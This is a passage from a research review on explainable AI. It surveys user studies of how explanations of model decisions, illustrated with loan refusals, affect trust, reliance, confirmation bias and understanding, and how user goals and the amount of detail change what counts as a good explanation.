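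In the second study, 41 online workers used one version or the other. They rated the emotion of their own writing, the emotion the system detected, and the system's accuracy. Among those who saw only the dial, perceived accuracy fell sharply as the two emotion ratings diverged (a correlation of −0.90). Among those who also saw coloured words, the correlation was only −0.18 and not statistically significant. Compared with the dial alone, the colours made the system seem more accurate to people it had surprised and less accurate to people it hadn't (a significant interaction, p = 0.022).

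The evidence that having a theory caused the difference is weaker. Springer and Whittaker did not measure in advance whether the online workers had a theory of how the system worked. They compared workers by how far the system's verdict differed from the workers' own. The evidence for a link with prior theories comes mainly from what participants said and wrote. One complained that the system had treated "thrilled" as positive in "I was not thrilled", and another that it could not understand context. People often assume that an AI reasons as they do, and these participants could see from the colours that this one didn't.

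They were right. The E-meter could not take context into account, and its predictions captured only a quarter of the variation in people's moods when its designers tested it. An explanation that lowers users' opinion of such a system may have improved their understanding of it, while the people it reassured may have become too forgiving. Springer and Whittaker measured perceived accuracy, so we can't tell from that measure whether a loss of confidence was justified.

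The effect of detail also differed between the two experiments. Kizilcec's disappointed learners seem to have lost some trust when they saw how the algorithm had treated each peer's grade, but people surprised by the E-meter benefited from seeing how it had treated each word. One possible reason is that people are hurt by a low grade but not by a misread mood. Another is that the coloured words explained the procedure, whereas the raw grades mainly gave learners more results to dispute.

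### Keeping or changing a decision

A loan officer's employer cares less about whether the officer trusts a system than about whether the officer makes better decisions. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied how explanations affect people's decisions and their beliefs about what the evidence means. In their first experiment, 607 laypeople decided whether to lend 10 units of money to each of a series of borrowers. The lender ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, including competitiveness, patience and agreeableness.

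Participants first made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. One group saw only the prediction, while the other also saw LIME scores for each trait. Finally, everyone judged the original ten borrowers again without help. Bauer and colleagues could then estimate how much weight participants gave each trait before, during and after using the AI.

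Predictions alone had no significant lasting effect on how much weight participants gave to borrowers' traits, but explanations did. At the start, participants leaned slightly against competitive borrowers and towards patient ones. The LIME scores matched these leanings, and afterwards participants gave competitiveness 149% more weight and patience 59% more. The scores also showed that agreeableness, the trait participants had relied on most, hardly mattered to the model's predictions. Participants gave it 45% less weight while the scores were on the screen, but returned to their earlier weighting once the scores were removed.

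The group with explanations also made worse decisions. With the AI's help, 57.5% of their choices earned them the most money possible, compared with 63.1% in the group that saw only predictions. In the final stage, the figures were 56.5% and 62.7%. Most of the harm came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that such a borrower would repay, people with explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people without them. Overruling it was a mistake whatever they believed about competitive people, because the prediction already took competitiveness into account and they were counting the same evidence twice.

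People can also give up beliefs too easily. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to guess either whether someone earned over $50,000 or what their profession was. Participants judged 16 cases alone and later the same cases with an AI's help, while thinking aloud. They saw feature attributions for half the cases, and for the rest they saw two similar people, with the AI's prediction and the right answer for each. The AI was right in 62.5% of the cases.

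| Task | Alone | With feature attributions | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Participants overruled the AI for three reasons: they had a strong hunch about the answer, they disagreed with how it had used a feature, or they saw signs that it was unreliable. One participant ignored its prediction about a truck driver because he knew that hauling goods can pay well. When a strong hunch matched the AI's prediction, some people didn't check the explanation at all. People with weak hunches studied the explanation closely and tended to defer to the AI if they found nothing wrong.

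When participants had been right alone and the AI was wrong, they kept their right answer only 43% of the time for income and 41% for profession with feature attributions, compared with 50% and 75% with similar cases. Seeing that the AI had misjudged both of the similar people often gave them the confidence to trust their own judgement. Some participants who saw feature attributions disagreed with the explanation but followed the prediction anyway. Chen and colleagues call their figures exploratory, and some of these percentages are based on fewer than 20 decisions. Still, they show that people do not always resist an explanation that contradicts their own judgement.

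In an exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of initial confidence was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting conflicting AI advice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases in which the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer. When the AI was right, people with experience of AI switched to its answer 47.1% of the time and people without it 51.0%. When the AI was wrong, it misled 32.3% of the experienced group and 40.2% of the others. Participants followed correct advice more often than incorrect advice, but they kept about half of the wrong answers that the AI could have corrected.

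Other recent studies have found less confirmation bias than one might expect. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), participants considered some explanations useful even though these contained conflicting signals and did not improve their accuracy. The researchers suspected that participants were picking out the parts that supported their existing view, which should have made them unusually confident and reluctant to change their minds. The study found no strong evidence of either effect, because people tended to keep their first decision whatever kind of explanation they saw.

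In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people labelled news articles with help from a GPT model. The model's explanations often reinforced their judgements but sometimes led them to reconsider, especially when an article had seemed neutral. Participants' political leanings had little effect on their decisions. More worryingly, their confidence rose even when the AI's label differed from the reference label, so explanations could persuade people of a wrong answer without appealing to their politics.

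### Bias or a sensible use of evidence?

People often rate an explanation more highly when it agrees with what they believe. Prior beliefs are often based on evidence, so it is reasonable to take them into account when judging a new claim. But the higher ratings may also reflect confirmation bias. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, who described this bias as a largely unintentional tendency that affects how people search for, interpret and remember evidence.

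Suppose a loan officer is 80% sure that an applicant will repay, and such judgements of hers are right 80% of the time. She consults a model that she knows is right 75% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to hers. Both will be right in 60% of such cases and both wrong in 5%, so when the model agrees with her, it has a 92% chance of being right. When it disagrees, the chance is only 43%. She therefore has good reason to find the model more credible when it agrees with her, and rating it that way would not by itself show that she was biased. But her ratings would be a poor guide for choosing explanations, because a system that relied on such ratings could end up telling users whatever they already believed.

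A better test is how far her belief moves. Her initial odds are 4 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, multiplies those odds by three if the model agrees with her (0.75 ÷ 0.25) and divides them by three if it disagrees. She should end up 92% sure after agreement and 57% sure after disagreement. If she rose to 92% after agreement but fell only to 75% after disagreement, she would be giving equally strong evidence less weight because she disliked its conclusion.

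The second experiment by Bauer and colleagues comes close to this test. They asked 153 German property professionals how much a flat's city, its balcony and the local share of Green voters each raised or lowered its price per square metre. Some then saw an AI's price predictions with SHAP values for these three features, and afterwards everyone estimated the effects again. An explanation counted as confirming if its SHAP value had the same sign as the expert's estimate, which happened about half the time.

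The table shows how much the experts' final estimates changed with the SHAP values they saw. A weight of 0 would mean the SHAP values had no influence, and a weight of 1 would mean each extra euro in a SHAP value added a euro to the expert's estimate.

| Experts' confidence in their first estimate | Weight when the explanation conflicted | Weight when it confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| All levels | 0.30 | 0.47 |
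| Low | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The difference was statistically significant overall and among confident experts, but not among those with low confidence. Bauer and colleagues conclude that this is confirmation bias, because someone following Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with her beliefs. The new beliefs also affected how the experts priced a flat in Chemnitz, an eastern city with a very different housing market. Those who had seen explanations estimated lower prices in districts with few Green voters and higher prices in districts with many. On average, this did not change the accuracy of their estimates.

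The experiment is the best evidence so far that people read AI explanations in a biased way, but the experts' behavior could still be reasonable. The Bayesian benchmark assumes that they had a settled view of how reliable the AI was. If they were unsure, each explanation was also evidence of its reliability. An experienced real estate agent would reasonably listen less to a colleague who had said that balconies lower prices. This would affect confident experts most, which is the pattern in the table. Conflicting explanations were probably also further from the experts' estimates than confirming ones, so some of the effect may come from distance rather than disagreement.

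People's behavior in the first experiment is harder to excuse, because counting competitiveness twice was an error by any standard and made their decisions worse. However, that experiment did not measure individual beliefs directly, and someone could make the same error with a trait they had no previous opinion about.

To separate the two readings, researchers would first record each person's belief and confidence. They would then establish the AI's reliability, for instance by letting participants check its answers on many practice cases, so that a surprising explanation gave participants little reason to change their opinion of the AI. Finally, they would randomly show people explanations that agreed or disagreed with them by the same amount, and compare the change in their beliefs with the change Bayes' rule predicts.

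Lombrozo's analysis of the alien diseases suggests also varying the strength of the evidence. Someone with a strong prior belief needs more evidence to change her mind but still gives each piece full weight, whereas a biased person discounts each piece that contradicts her belief. In Lombrozo's experiment, participants' choices responded to the disease frequencies about as much as Bayes' rule requires, so their preference for simplicity looked like a prior belief rather than a failure to weigh evidence. The same analysis could show whether a loan officer who resists a model's explanation is ignoring it or has not yet seen enough evidence to outweigh what she knows.

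## How do a user's goals change what counts as a good explanation?

Two people with the same knowledge and beliefs about a refused loan can want different explanations because one hopes to reapply and the other is looking for mistakes. Harding and colleagues criticize most philosophers for leaving such purposes out of their theories. Even James Woodward, whose account appeals to the usefulness of causal knowledge, lets context determine little more than the contrast in a why-question, such as why the loan was refused rather than approved. Psychologists have tested whether a person's task makes a further difference.

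### The same facts, different tasks

Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, compared three kinds of explanation. For example, a kangaroo's long tail can have a formal explanation (the animal is a kangaroo, and kangaroos have long tails), a mechanistic one (certain genes made the tail grow) and a teleological one (the tail helps the animal balance). All three can be true at once. The researchers expected people to prefer whichever kind helped with the predictions they had to make.

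In the first experiment, 412 people read about 16 invented organisms and objects. One was the glenta, a microorganism with light-seeking receptors. During the day, these receptors make it rise to the ocean's surface, where it replenishes its oxygen. Participants then read an explanation of why a particular glenta rises and rated it from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). Some explanations were circular, such as "because some things can rise to the ocean's surface".

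After each rating, three of the four groups also predicted whether a hidden organism would rise. One group learned only whether it was a glenta, another only whether it had the receptors, and the third only whether it needed oxygen. All four groups had read the same facts, so only the task differed. The table gives the average ratings.

| Basis for predictions | Formal | Mechanistic | Teleological | Circular |
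|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 4.03 | 7.46 | 7.27 | 2.04 |
| Cause | 3.64 | 7.44 | 6.57 | 1.85 |
| Function | 3.52 | 6.64 | 7.49 | 1.97 |
| No predictions | 3.04 | 6.76 | 7.22 | 1.63 |

People rated each kind of explanation higher when it suited their task. Compared with the average of the other two prediction groups, the gain was 0.45 points for formal explanations, 0.39 for mechanistic ones and 0.57 for teleological ones, all statistically significant. The gain for mechanistic explanations arose because people predicting from functions rated them lower; the group predicting from categories rated them as highly as the group predicting from causes did. The task affected ratings much less than the kind of explanation did, since every group rated mechanistic explanations at least three points above formal ones.

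In the second experiment, 496 people played a museum assistant who had to group the exhibits, find out what produced their features, or find out what the features were for. The questions stated the alternative, for example by asking why a refrigerator gets colder when food is close to spoiling, rather than staying as it was. The task therefore couldn't affect ratings by changing which alternative people had in mind. People looking for causes still rated mechanistic explanations higher than people looking for functions did (7.29 against 6.19), and rated teleological explanations lower (6.90 against 7.52). The grouping task did not significantly raise ratings of formal explanations. The researchers excluded another 317 people who failed a memory check, so these results describe fairly attentive readers.

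The third experiment, with 246 people, tested whether a task changes ratings by making causes or functions useful or just by drawing attention to them. Some participants played a guessing game in which they chose a hint about either a cause or a function, and saw that one type led to a right guess 90–95% of the time and the other 55–60%. People who learned that causes made better hints rated mechanistic explanations at 7.97, compared with 6.78 among people who learned that functions did. Ratings of teleological explanations hardly changed. A separate shopping game drew even more attention to causes or functions without making them useful, and it had no effect on ratings. Usefulness therefore seems to explain the effect better than attention does, although the direct comparison between the two games was not statistically significant (p = 0.098).

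These experiments measured which explanations people liked. Vasilyeva and colleagues used the predictions in the first experiment only to keep participants focused and did not analyse them, so we can't tell whether the preferred explanations led to better predictions. In *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective*, Lombrozo and Liquin (2023) review related work and conclude that people find explanations more satisfying when they seem to support useful learning, but that people don't always judge usefulness correctly.

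### Filling the gap behind a surprise

Participants in these experiments received their tasks from a researcher. In everyday life, people often start looking for an explanation because something has surprised them. The computer scientist David Leake built a theory of explanation on this observation. In *Abduction, Experience, and Goals* (1995), he describes John, who broke into a cash machine, and gives four explanations that could all be true:

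- John needed money to repay a loan shark.
- He thought a cash machine would be easier to rob than a bank.
- Mark was ill, so John had to take his place.
- The bank had removed its security camera for repair.

An explanation needs to mention Mark's illness if the listener expected him to commit the robbery, and the camera if the listener thought the machine was secure.

This resembles the theory of contrasts, but Leake adds that two people can ask the same question and need different answers. Suppose both are surprised that nobody saw John. "The lights were broken" helps the one who thought the machine was well lit, but not the one who knew it was dark and expected a guard with night-vision goggles to see him. According to Leake, a good explanation of a surprise has to show both why the event happened and where the person's earlier reasoning went wrong. A loan officer who asks why the model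 refused an applicant needs the correct debt figure if she misread the debts as 36% of income, or the correct limit if she thinks the limit is 50%.

Whether an explanation is good also depends on what the person plans to do next. Leake (1991), in *Goal-based Explanation Evaluation*, argues that a surprise leads to a goal, the goal to a plan, and the plan to a need for particular information. His program ACCEPTER judged about 30 explanations of events in news stories by checking whether they contained that information. The table paraphrases ACCEPTER's tests for three purposes and applies them to loans.

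| Purpose | What the explanation must cite | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Predict similar events | Causes that make the event likely, occur early enough to give warning, include something unusual, and are possible to find out about | An adviser learns to check customers' debts before they apply |
| Repair the present problem | A cause that will keep producing the problem, that no other fault will bring back, and that the person can fix | The officer corrects an outdated debt figure at its source |
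| Prevent a repeat | A cause that the person can block | The applicant pays down her debts |

An explanation can meet the criteria for one purpose but not for another. In Leake's Challenger example, an engineer who knows only that flames burned through the booster could predict another explosion, but too late to stop it. An engineer who knows that cold weather made the seals brittle can postpone the launch when it is cold. Similarly, "your debts were above 40% when you applied" explains a refusal, but an adviser who sees customers' debts only after they apply can't use it to warn them beforehand.

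ACCEPTER relied on its user to state what an explanation was for. Leake left open how a system might work out which goal a surprise prompts, which is the harder problem for software that has no information about its users.

### Questions users ask

Researchers can find out what people want to know about a system by collecting their questions. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, trace a widely used list of question types to Brian Lim and Anind Dey's 2009 online survey about context-aware systems, which adapt to a user's situation. The table applies the main types to the refused applicant, assuming she earns $50,000 a year and owes $23,000.

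| Type | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What | What did the model decide? | It declined the loan. |
| Why | Why did it decline? | Her debts are 46% of her income and the limit is 40%. |
| Why not | Why didn't it approve? | Approval requires low debts and a clean payment record, and she has only the clean record. |
| What if | What if she paid off $2,000? | Her debts would still be 42% of her income, so it would decline again. |
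| How to | How could she get a loan? | She could pay off $3,000 and keep making her payments on time. |

The list also includes questions about the system's inputs, the certainty of its outputs, and when it produces a given result. For an applicant planning her finances, the answer in the last row is more useful than the one in the second, though both are true. With only a "what if" tool, she might have to try several amounts before finding one that worked.

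Lim and colleagues later linked the question types to three goals: narrowing down causes, learning general patterns, and predicting or controlling what a system does. Jin and colleagues point out that these links are mainly conceptual and lack evidence from users. Lim and Dey also found that people with the same goal may ask different questions. Those who wanted to know how a mobile app would behave in a new situation might ask "what if", but might also try out the situation and then ask "why". A system that answered only the question type supposedly matched to their goal would have hindered some of them.

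### Aims that conflict

The organisation that provides an explanation also has goals. Tintarev and Masthoff's *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* lists seven aims that an explanation of a recommendation can serve. The film examples in the table are invented.

| Aim | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works | "People who share your ratings liked this film." |
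| Scrutability | Let users correct the system | "We think you like horror. Is that right?" |
| Trust | Raise users' confidence in the system | "You enjoyed eight of our last ten suggestions." |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | "It's a slow drama with very little dialogue." |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | "Everyone is talking about this film." |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | "Comedy, 90 minutes." |
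| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use | A friendly summary that opens with the user's favourite actor |

An explanation can aim for satisfaction (whether users like it), transparency (what they can understand) or effectiveness (how well they decide). Tintarev and Masthoff advise designers to choose their main aims before they build or test anything, because improving an explanation for one aim can make it worse for another. In their experiments on personalised descriptions, they found this tension between satisfaction and effectiveness.

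Persuasiveness and effectiveness conflict in an example that Tintarev and Masthoff (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations*, take from earlier research. Herlocker and colleagues (2000) compared many ways of explaining a film recommendation. Participants were most likely to want to see the film when a bar chart showed how many similar users had rated it good, OK or bad. Bilgic and Mooney (2005) tested this type of chart on book recommendations. They asked people to rate a book after seeing only the explanation, then again after learning more about the book. The chart caused people to overestimate the books, rating them higher at first than they did later.

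A shop that judged the chart by sales might keep it, but a customer who wanted to avoid dull books would be better off without it. The original film ratings leaned positive, so the charts may have looked more encouraging than they should have. Leake gives a cruder example from the film *Breaking Away*, in which a used car dies during a test drive. The salesman tells the buyer that he must have put expensive petrol in it by mistake, and that the car hates it. This explanation is false, but it suits his goal of selling the car.

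### Does a person's role reveal their goal?

Designers rarely know what a user is trying to do at a given moment, but they often know the user's job. They may therefore write one explanation per role, as the bank did for the applicant, the loan officer and the auditor. Leake quotes a 1961 passage in which the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson illustrates how explanations of a fatal road accident vary with role. A physician would attribute the death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake, and a town planner to tall shrubs at the corner.

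A person's role is a useful guide partly because it limits what they can do. Leake recounts that after the Challenger disaster, astronauts could refuse to fly, managers could change the launch conditions, and the company that made the boosters could redesign the seals. Each group therefore had a reason to focus on the causes it could control. Similarly, a bank's developer can change the model, the loan officer can correct a file, and the applicant can pay down her debts. The applicant can't retrain the model, so telling her how to do it wouldn't help her, regardless of her mood or plans.

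Jin and colleagues think that role predicts needs better for some users than for others. In their view, technical users want explanations mainly to debug, understand and improve a model, so their needs are fairly uniform. Other users' needs vary with their role, task and goal. For example, when an AI estimates the price of a house, the seller may want to know how to raise the house's value, while an estate agent may want to know why the estimate differs from her own.

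The same researchers also found differences among lay users. They interviewed 32 laypeople about four kinds of decision, in health, safety, finance and education. Participants chose and sorted cards showing twelve forms of explanation, including feature attributions, similar cases and decision rules, and used them to help design mock-ups. The explanations they needed depended on whether they wanted to decide how far to trust the AI, check it for bias, settle a disagreement with it, learn from it, or improve the outcome it predicted. Because this evidence covers only what people ask for when they look at cards, it does not show which explanations would have improved their decisions.

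People with the same role, such as employees, can have equally different goals. Leake imagines a company that lays off a fifth of its workers after promising not to. One worker who has lost his job wants to recognise the warning signs next time, so he should hear that the falling share price put pressure on the managers to cut costs. Another is deciding whether to wait for the company to call him back, so he needs to know whether the causes are temporary. A third still has a job and wants to make it more secure, so it would help to know that the workers had no union contract to protect them.

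One person can also have several goals, at once or in turn. Vasilyeva and colleagues describe Ana, a student who wants to know why kangaroos have long tails. She may be trying to diagnose an illness, understand marsupials, pass an exam and impress her teacher all at once. Their experiments show that a task can change people's preferences even without a difference in role, since all the participants came from the same pool of online workers. But each participant had only one task, so the results don't show what happens when someone switches tasks.

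An older experiment by Hale and Barsalou, which Vasilyeva and colleagues discuss, comes closer. Participants kept the same role but changed tasks, first learning how a system worked and then looking for faults in it. They gave different types of explanation in the two phases. However, they also knew more by the second phase and had received different instructions, so the change of goal may not have caused the difference.

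The evidence favours using a person's role to decide which explanations to make available, and their current task to choose among them. In one morning, a loan officer might check a suspicious refusal, advise the applicant and prepare for an audit. She would need the input data for the first task, a "how to" answer for the second and the full rule for the third, and a screen designed for "loan officers" could easily leave one of them out. A stronger test would give developers, loan officers and applicants the same series of tasks, with several explanations for each, and measure whether role or task better predicts which explanation leads to the best decisions.

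## How much detail should an explanation give, and does it help to offer several levels?

A bank that knows what an applicant wants to do still has to decide how much to tell her. A full account of a real credit model could run to many pages. The bank could send her all of it, a one-paragraph summary, or the summary with the option to ask for the rest. Researchers have tried each approach.

### Soundness and completeness

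A designer can shorten an explanation by describing a simpler model than the real one, or by leaving out parts of the real one. The first method makes the explanation less sound, and the second makes it less complete. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) defines soundness as how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system ("nothing but the truth") and completeness as how much of the system it describes ("the whole truth"), and treats both as matters of degree.

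Suppose a bank's model uses 200 inputs, and the rule "decline if debts exceed 40% of income" happens to match its decision for nine applicants in ten. A letter that presents this rule as the model's reasoning is unsound and will mislead the other one in ten. If the letter instead correctly reports the effects of just five inputs, it is sound but very incomplete.

Kulesza and colleagues tested different mixes of the two with a music recommender. The 17 participants were aged 19 to 34 and had no background in computer science. Each named five artists, and the system found the 15 most similar listeners among about 200,000 users of the site Last.fm. It picked 20 more artists that those listeners played, then used 100 decision trees to predict which of these artists' songs the participant would like. Participants listened to up to eight of the recommended songs, with explanations on paper. After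 each song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had recommended it.

| Soundness and completeness | Explanation of the song | Similar listeners shown | Confidence score | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | A sample of the real decision trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Both medium | One tree that approximates them | 10 | Yes | No |
| High soundness, low completeness | A sample of the real decision trees | 5 | No | No |
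| Low soundness, high completeness | A single feature, such as loudness | 15 | Yes | Yes |

Everyone also received a full list of the song features the recommender could use. The researchers scored each person's mental model by subtracting the number of incorrect statements about the system from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

People given the fullest explanations achieved three of the four highest scores, and only they correctly described how the system chose songs. The researchers had expected these explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to offer the best balance, but most of the medium group scored near the bottom. So did people given sound but incomplete explanations, who had to make sense of the decision trees without an overview.

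Some additions helped more than others. Only two participants mentioned the confidence score. People rarely consulted the overview, but half of those who did then described the process correctly, a higher proportion than for any other sheet.

Participants' understanding of the system did not match their trust in it. The group whose explanations cited a single feature had the second-highest average mental-model score and found the explanations well worth the effort of reading. Yet its members gave the three lowest trust ratings, and one could not see why the system kept returning to loudness. Participants also couldn't tell whether explanations lacked soundness or completeness. Their ratings of the two differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale.

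This was a qualitative study with four or five people in each group, so one unusual participant could have changed the results. The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of soundness from that of the overview. Kulesza and colleagues noticed that fewer people understood how the system chose artists as soundness rose. Differences in who had the overview could explain this, because everyone in the low-soundness group had it, but only about half of the people given high-soundness explanations did. The conditions were also unusually favourable to long explanations, because participants spent up to two hours with a researcher who kept asking them questions. Kulesza and colleagues cite earlier work by Bunt and colleagues in which people who had no control over a system showed very little interest in any explanation of it.

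Even a complete list of features did not convince people that it was complete. At some point, every participant assumed that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One woman read the list several times and still asked whether the recommender used the lyrics. A bank that lists all of its model's inputs may therefore need to add that the model uses no others.

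### What extra detail costs

Irrelevant details can also lead people to the wrong conclusions. One such error is the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked people to make predictions from useful information, either alone or mixed with irrelevant details. As Miller describes it, participants predicted the average grade of a student called David, who studied for either 3 or 31 hours a week. Irrelevant facts about David led people to predict a higher grade when he studied for 3 hours and a lower one when he studied for 31. The effect was stronger among people whom the researchers had made accountable for their predictions.

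Tetlock and Boettger suggest, much as Hilton does in his account of conversation, that people try to use every detail because they assume it is relevant. In a later study by Tetlock and colleagues, the effect disappeared when participants no longer had reason to assume this.

How people receive information also matters. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) cites a 2004 study by LaBella and Koehler in which people revised their beliefs after each piece of evidence and largely ignored the neutral pieces. In the paper's own experiments, however, uninformative clues presented as a narrative often led people to reset their belief to exactly 50%, discarding the evidence they had already gathered.

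None of this research tested explanations of AI models, but a chart of 30 feature attributions is somewhat like the description of David if 25 of them are close to zero. An applicant who assumes the bank lists only what matters might underestimate the role of her debts. Grouping the 25 under a label such as "other inputs with almost no effect" would at least show her which ones to ignore.

Relevant detail takes time to use. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how much in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They ran six online experiments in which a fictional AI recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. The explanations were lists of if-then rules. One rule might be that an alien who is calm when the weather is sunny wants vegetables and grains. Participants used the rules to answer three kinds of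 question: what the system would recommend, whether a given recommendation was consistent with the rules, and whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed.

The researchers varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10), the length of each rule's outcome, how often each condition appeared, and the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5). A new concept was a combination of conditions that recurred in several rules. The table shows how much longer people took to reach a correct answer with each addition.

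| Addition | Extra seconds, medicines | Extra seconds, meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each outcome | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more appearance of each condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Over the ranges tested, going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, and going from two rules to ten added eight or nine. The effect of new concepts was statistically significant in both settings, the effects of length in only one, and the effect of repetition in neither.

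People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the explanation defined a named concept once and then reused the term than when the rules spelled out the conditions each time. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. If so, a bank may do better to repeat the conditions in a letter than to define "strained finances" at the top and use the phrase further down.

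The type of question mattered at least as much as the explanation. People took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to work out whether a changed fact would change the answer than to predict a recommendation, and they usually got it wrong more often. A refused applicant asks this type of question when she wonders what would happen if she paid off part of her debts, so it may be better to give her the answer than rules for working it out.

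None of the changes to the explanations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so people may have made up for harder explanations by taking more time. They also excluded 533 of the 900 people they recruited, nearly all for failing practice questions, and those people might have made more mistakes as the rules grew longer. Participants did rate the more complex explanations as harder to use, though slower work also meant lower hourly pay.

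The music study and the alien experiments tested different kinds of detail, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. The overview in the music study described a process that the researchers later asked about. In the alien experiments, a longer list mostly added rules for other situations, and people had to search through them to find the rule they needed. Detail seems to help readers when it answers a question they have, and otherwise to slow them down.

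The amount of detail may also affect whether people follow advice. Lage and colleagues cite 2015 research by Bussone and colleagues on systems that support clinical decisions. Very detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance, while short or absent ones avoided over-reliance but reduced trust. If that holds elsewhere, a loan officer might accept a system's mistaken refusal of a loan because a long explanation made the decision look thorough.

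Very short texts also have drawbacks. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they read news articles with notices about the use of AI. One-line notices demanded more attention, with longer fixations and more eye movements, while detailed notices did not, even though they were longer. Interviews suggested that the short notices made readers wonder what exactly the AI had done. Neither pupil size nor readers' ratings of their workload differed between the notices. These notices were labels rather than explanations of a model's output, but a statement such as "we used an automated system to assess your application" could easily have a similar effect.

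### Short first, more on request

A bank could offer both a and a one-sentence explanation and the whole rule if its readers want different amounts of detail. *Designing effective explainable AI* (Maathuis et al., 2026) found such differences in preferences for explanations of decisions about business credit and possible insurance fraud. People who used the systems at work preferred concise explanations, such as a few rules or a plot comparing the case with similar ones. Compliance officers, consultants and developers often favoured more complete and technical versions. The study was small and recorded preferences, so it doesn't show which version would have served either group better.

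Progressive disclosure is a common way to offer several levels of detail. The system shows a short explanation first and reveals more in steps or on request. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* recommends it after observing that users often read only the first sentence of a long text. One expert interviewed for that paper complained of systems that present 30 plots at once.

Springer and Whittaker (2018) arrived at the idea in *Progressive Disclosure* through two studies of the E-meter, their mood-reading system. In the first, participants used both the version with only a dial and the version that also coloured each word. The researchers recruited 100 people online and kept 74 after checking their written answers.

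Participants first watched animations of both versions, which used Latin filler text so that nobody could judge how the system rated particular words. They expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate (4.57 against 4.24). They then used each version while writing about an emotional experience. When Springer and Whittaker asked which they would use again, 37 chose the coloured words and 37 chose the dial alone. Ratings of trust and accuracy did not differ between the versions either.

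The two results aren't directly comparable, because the early enthusiasm was for accuracy and the later question was about preference. Still, people's accuracy ratings after use predicted their choice fairly well, so experience had probably changed some minds. Thirteen participants called the colours distracting, although scores on a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. Others noticed mistakes. One man rejected the colours because the system had marked "isolated", the most negative word in his text, as unimportant.

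Some people also preferred the dial because they misunderstood it. Nearly a quarter of those who chose it believed that it considered the whole context of their writing, but both versions ran the same model, which scored words one at a time. With less information, these users overestimated the system, so their preference is a poor reason to hide detail.

In the second study, 12 students thought aloud as they wrote. Half saw the colours as they typed, and half saw them only after finishing and pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Two recordings failed, leaving ten interviews to analyse. Several students wanted the system to highlight only the important words. Some objected that it had marked "I" as slightly negative, although research links frequent use of "I" with low mood. Others expected the dial to show the ratio of positive to negative words and were confused when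 a mostly green text received a negative score. One of them eventually realised that a single word such as "upset" could outweigh several mildly positive ones.

Springer and Whittaker concluded that a system should first help people form a simple working theory and then let them refine it, an approach called progressive disclosure. This is a reasonable reading of the interviews, but they did not compare how well the two groups understood the system, so their study did not test this approach. They also suggested that users may benefit from early feedback that hides possible errors, but those errors may be the most useful thing to see for someone deciding whether to rely on the system.

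In *Is More Always Better?*, Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues (2022) built a system that recommended tweets to researchers and could explain its recommendations at three levels of detail. To make the recommendations, it compared each tweet with interests it had inferred from the researchers' publications.

| Level | How to reach it | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Always visible | The matching interest, highlighted in the tweet, and a similarity score |
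| Intermediate | Click "Why this tweet?" | A heat map comparing each of the user's interests with each keyword in the tweet |
| Advanced | Click "more" | The steps of the algorithm, illustrated with example values |

The 31 participants rated every level on the seven aims from Tintarev and Masthoff's list. Of the 26 who commented on the idea of levels, 23 found it helpful to choose how much to see. One said he would want more detail when something went wrong. Nine thought the advanced level might be too much for a normal user, and five participants said they would rather have a single explanation.

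Chatti and colleagues also asked whether the best level depended on the person. People who scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, were less satisfied with the advanced level than other people were, although one would expect them to like it. Those familiar with data visualisation trusted it less than the intermediate one. Their comments suggest this was because the advanced explanation was hard to read and showed the same example values for every tweet instead of the user's own data. These participants may have wanted more detail and been annoyed not to get it.

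The statistics also need caution because the study made 42 tests, checking whether each of six personal characteristics changed people's reactions to the levels on each of seven aims. Six results were statistically significant, when about two would be expected by chance, and the smallest p-value was 0.030. The comments on choice are stronger evidence, but only that people liked having levels. The researchers asked everyone to study all three levels, so the experiment can't show which one people would open on their own. It also didn't test what people understood.

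### Content, order and choice

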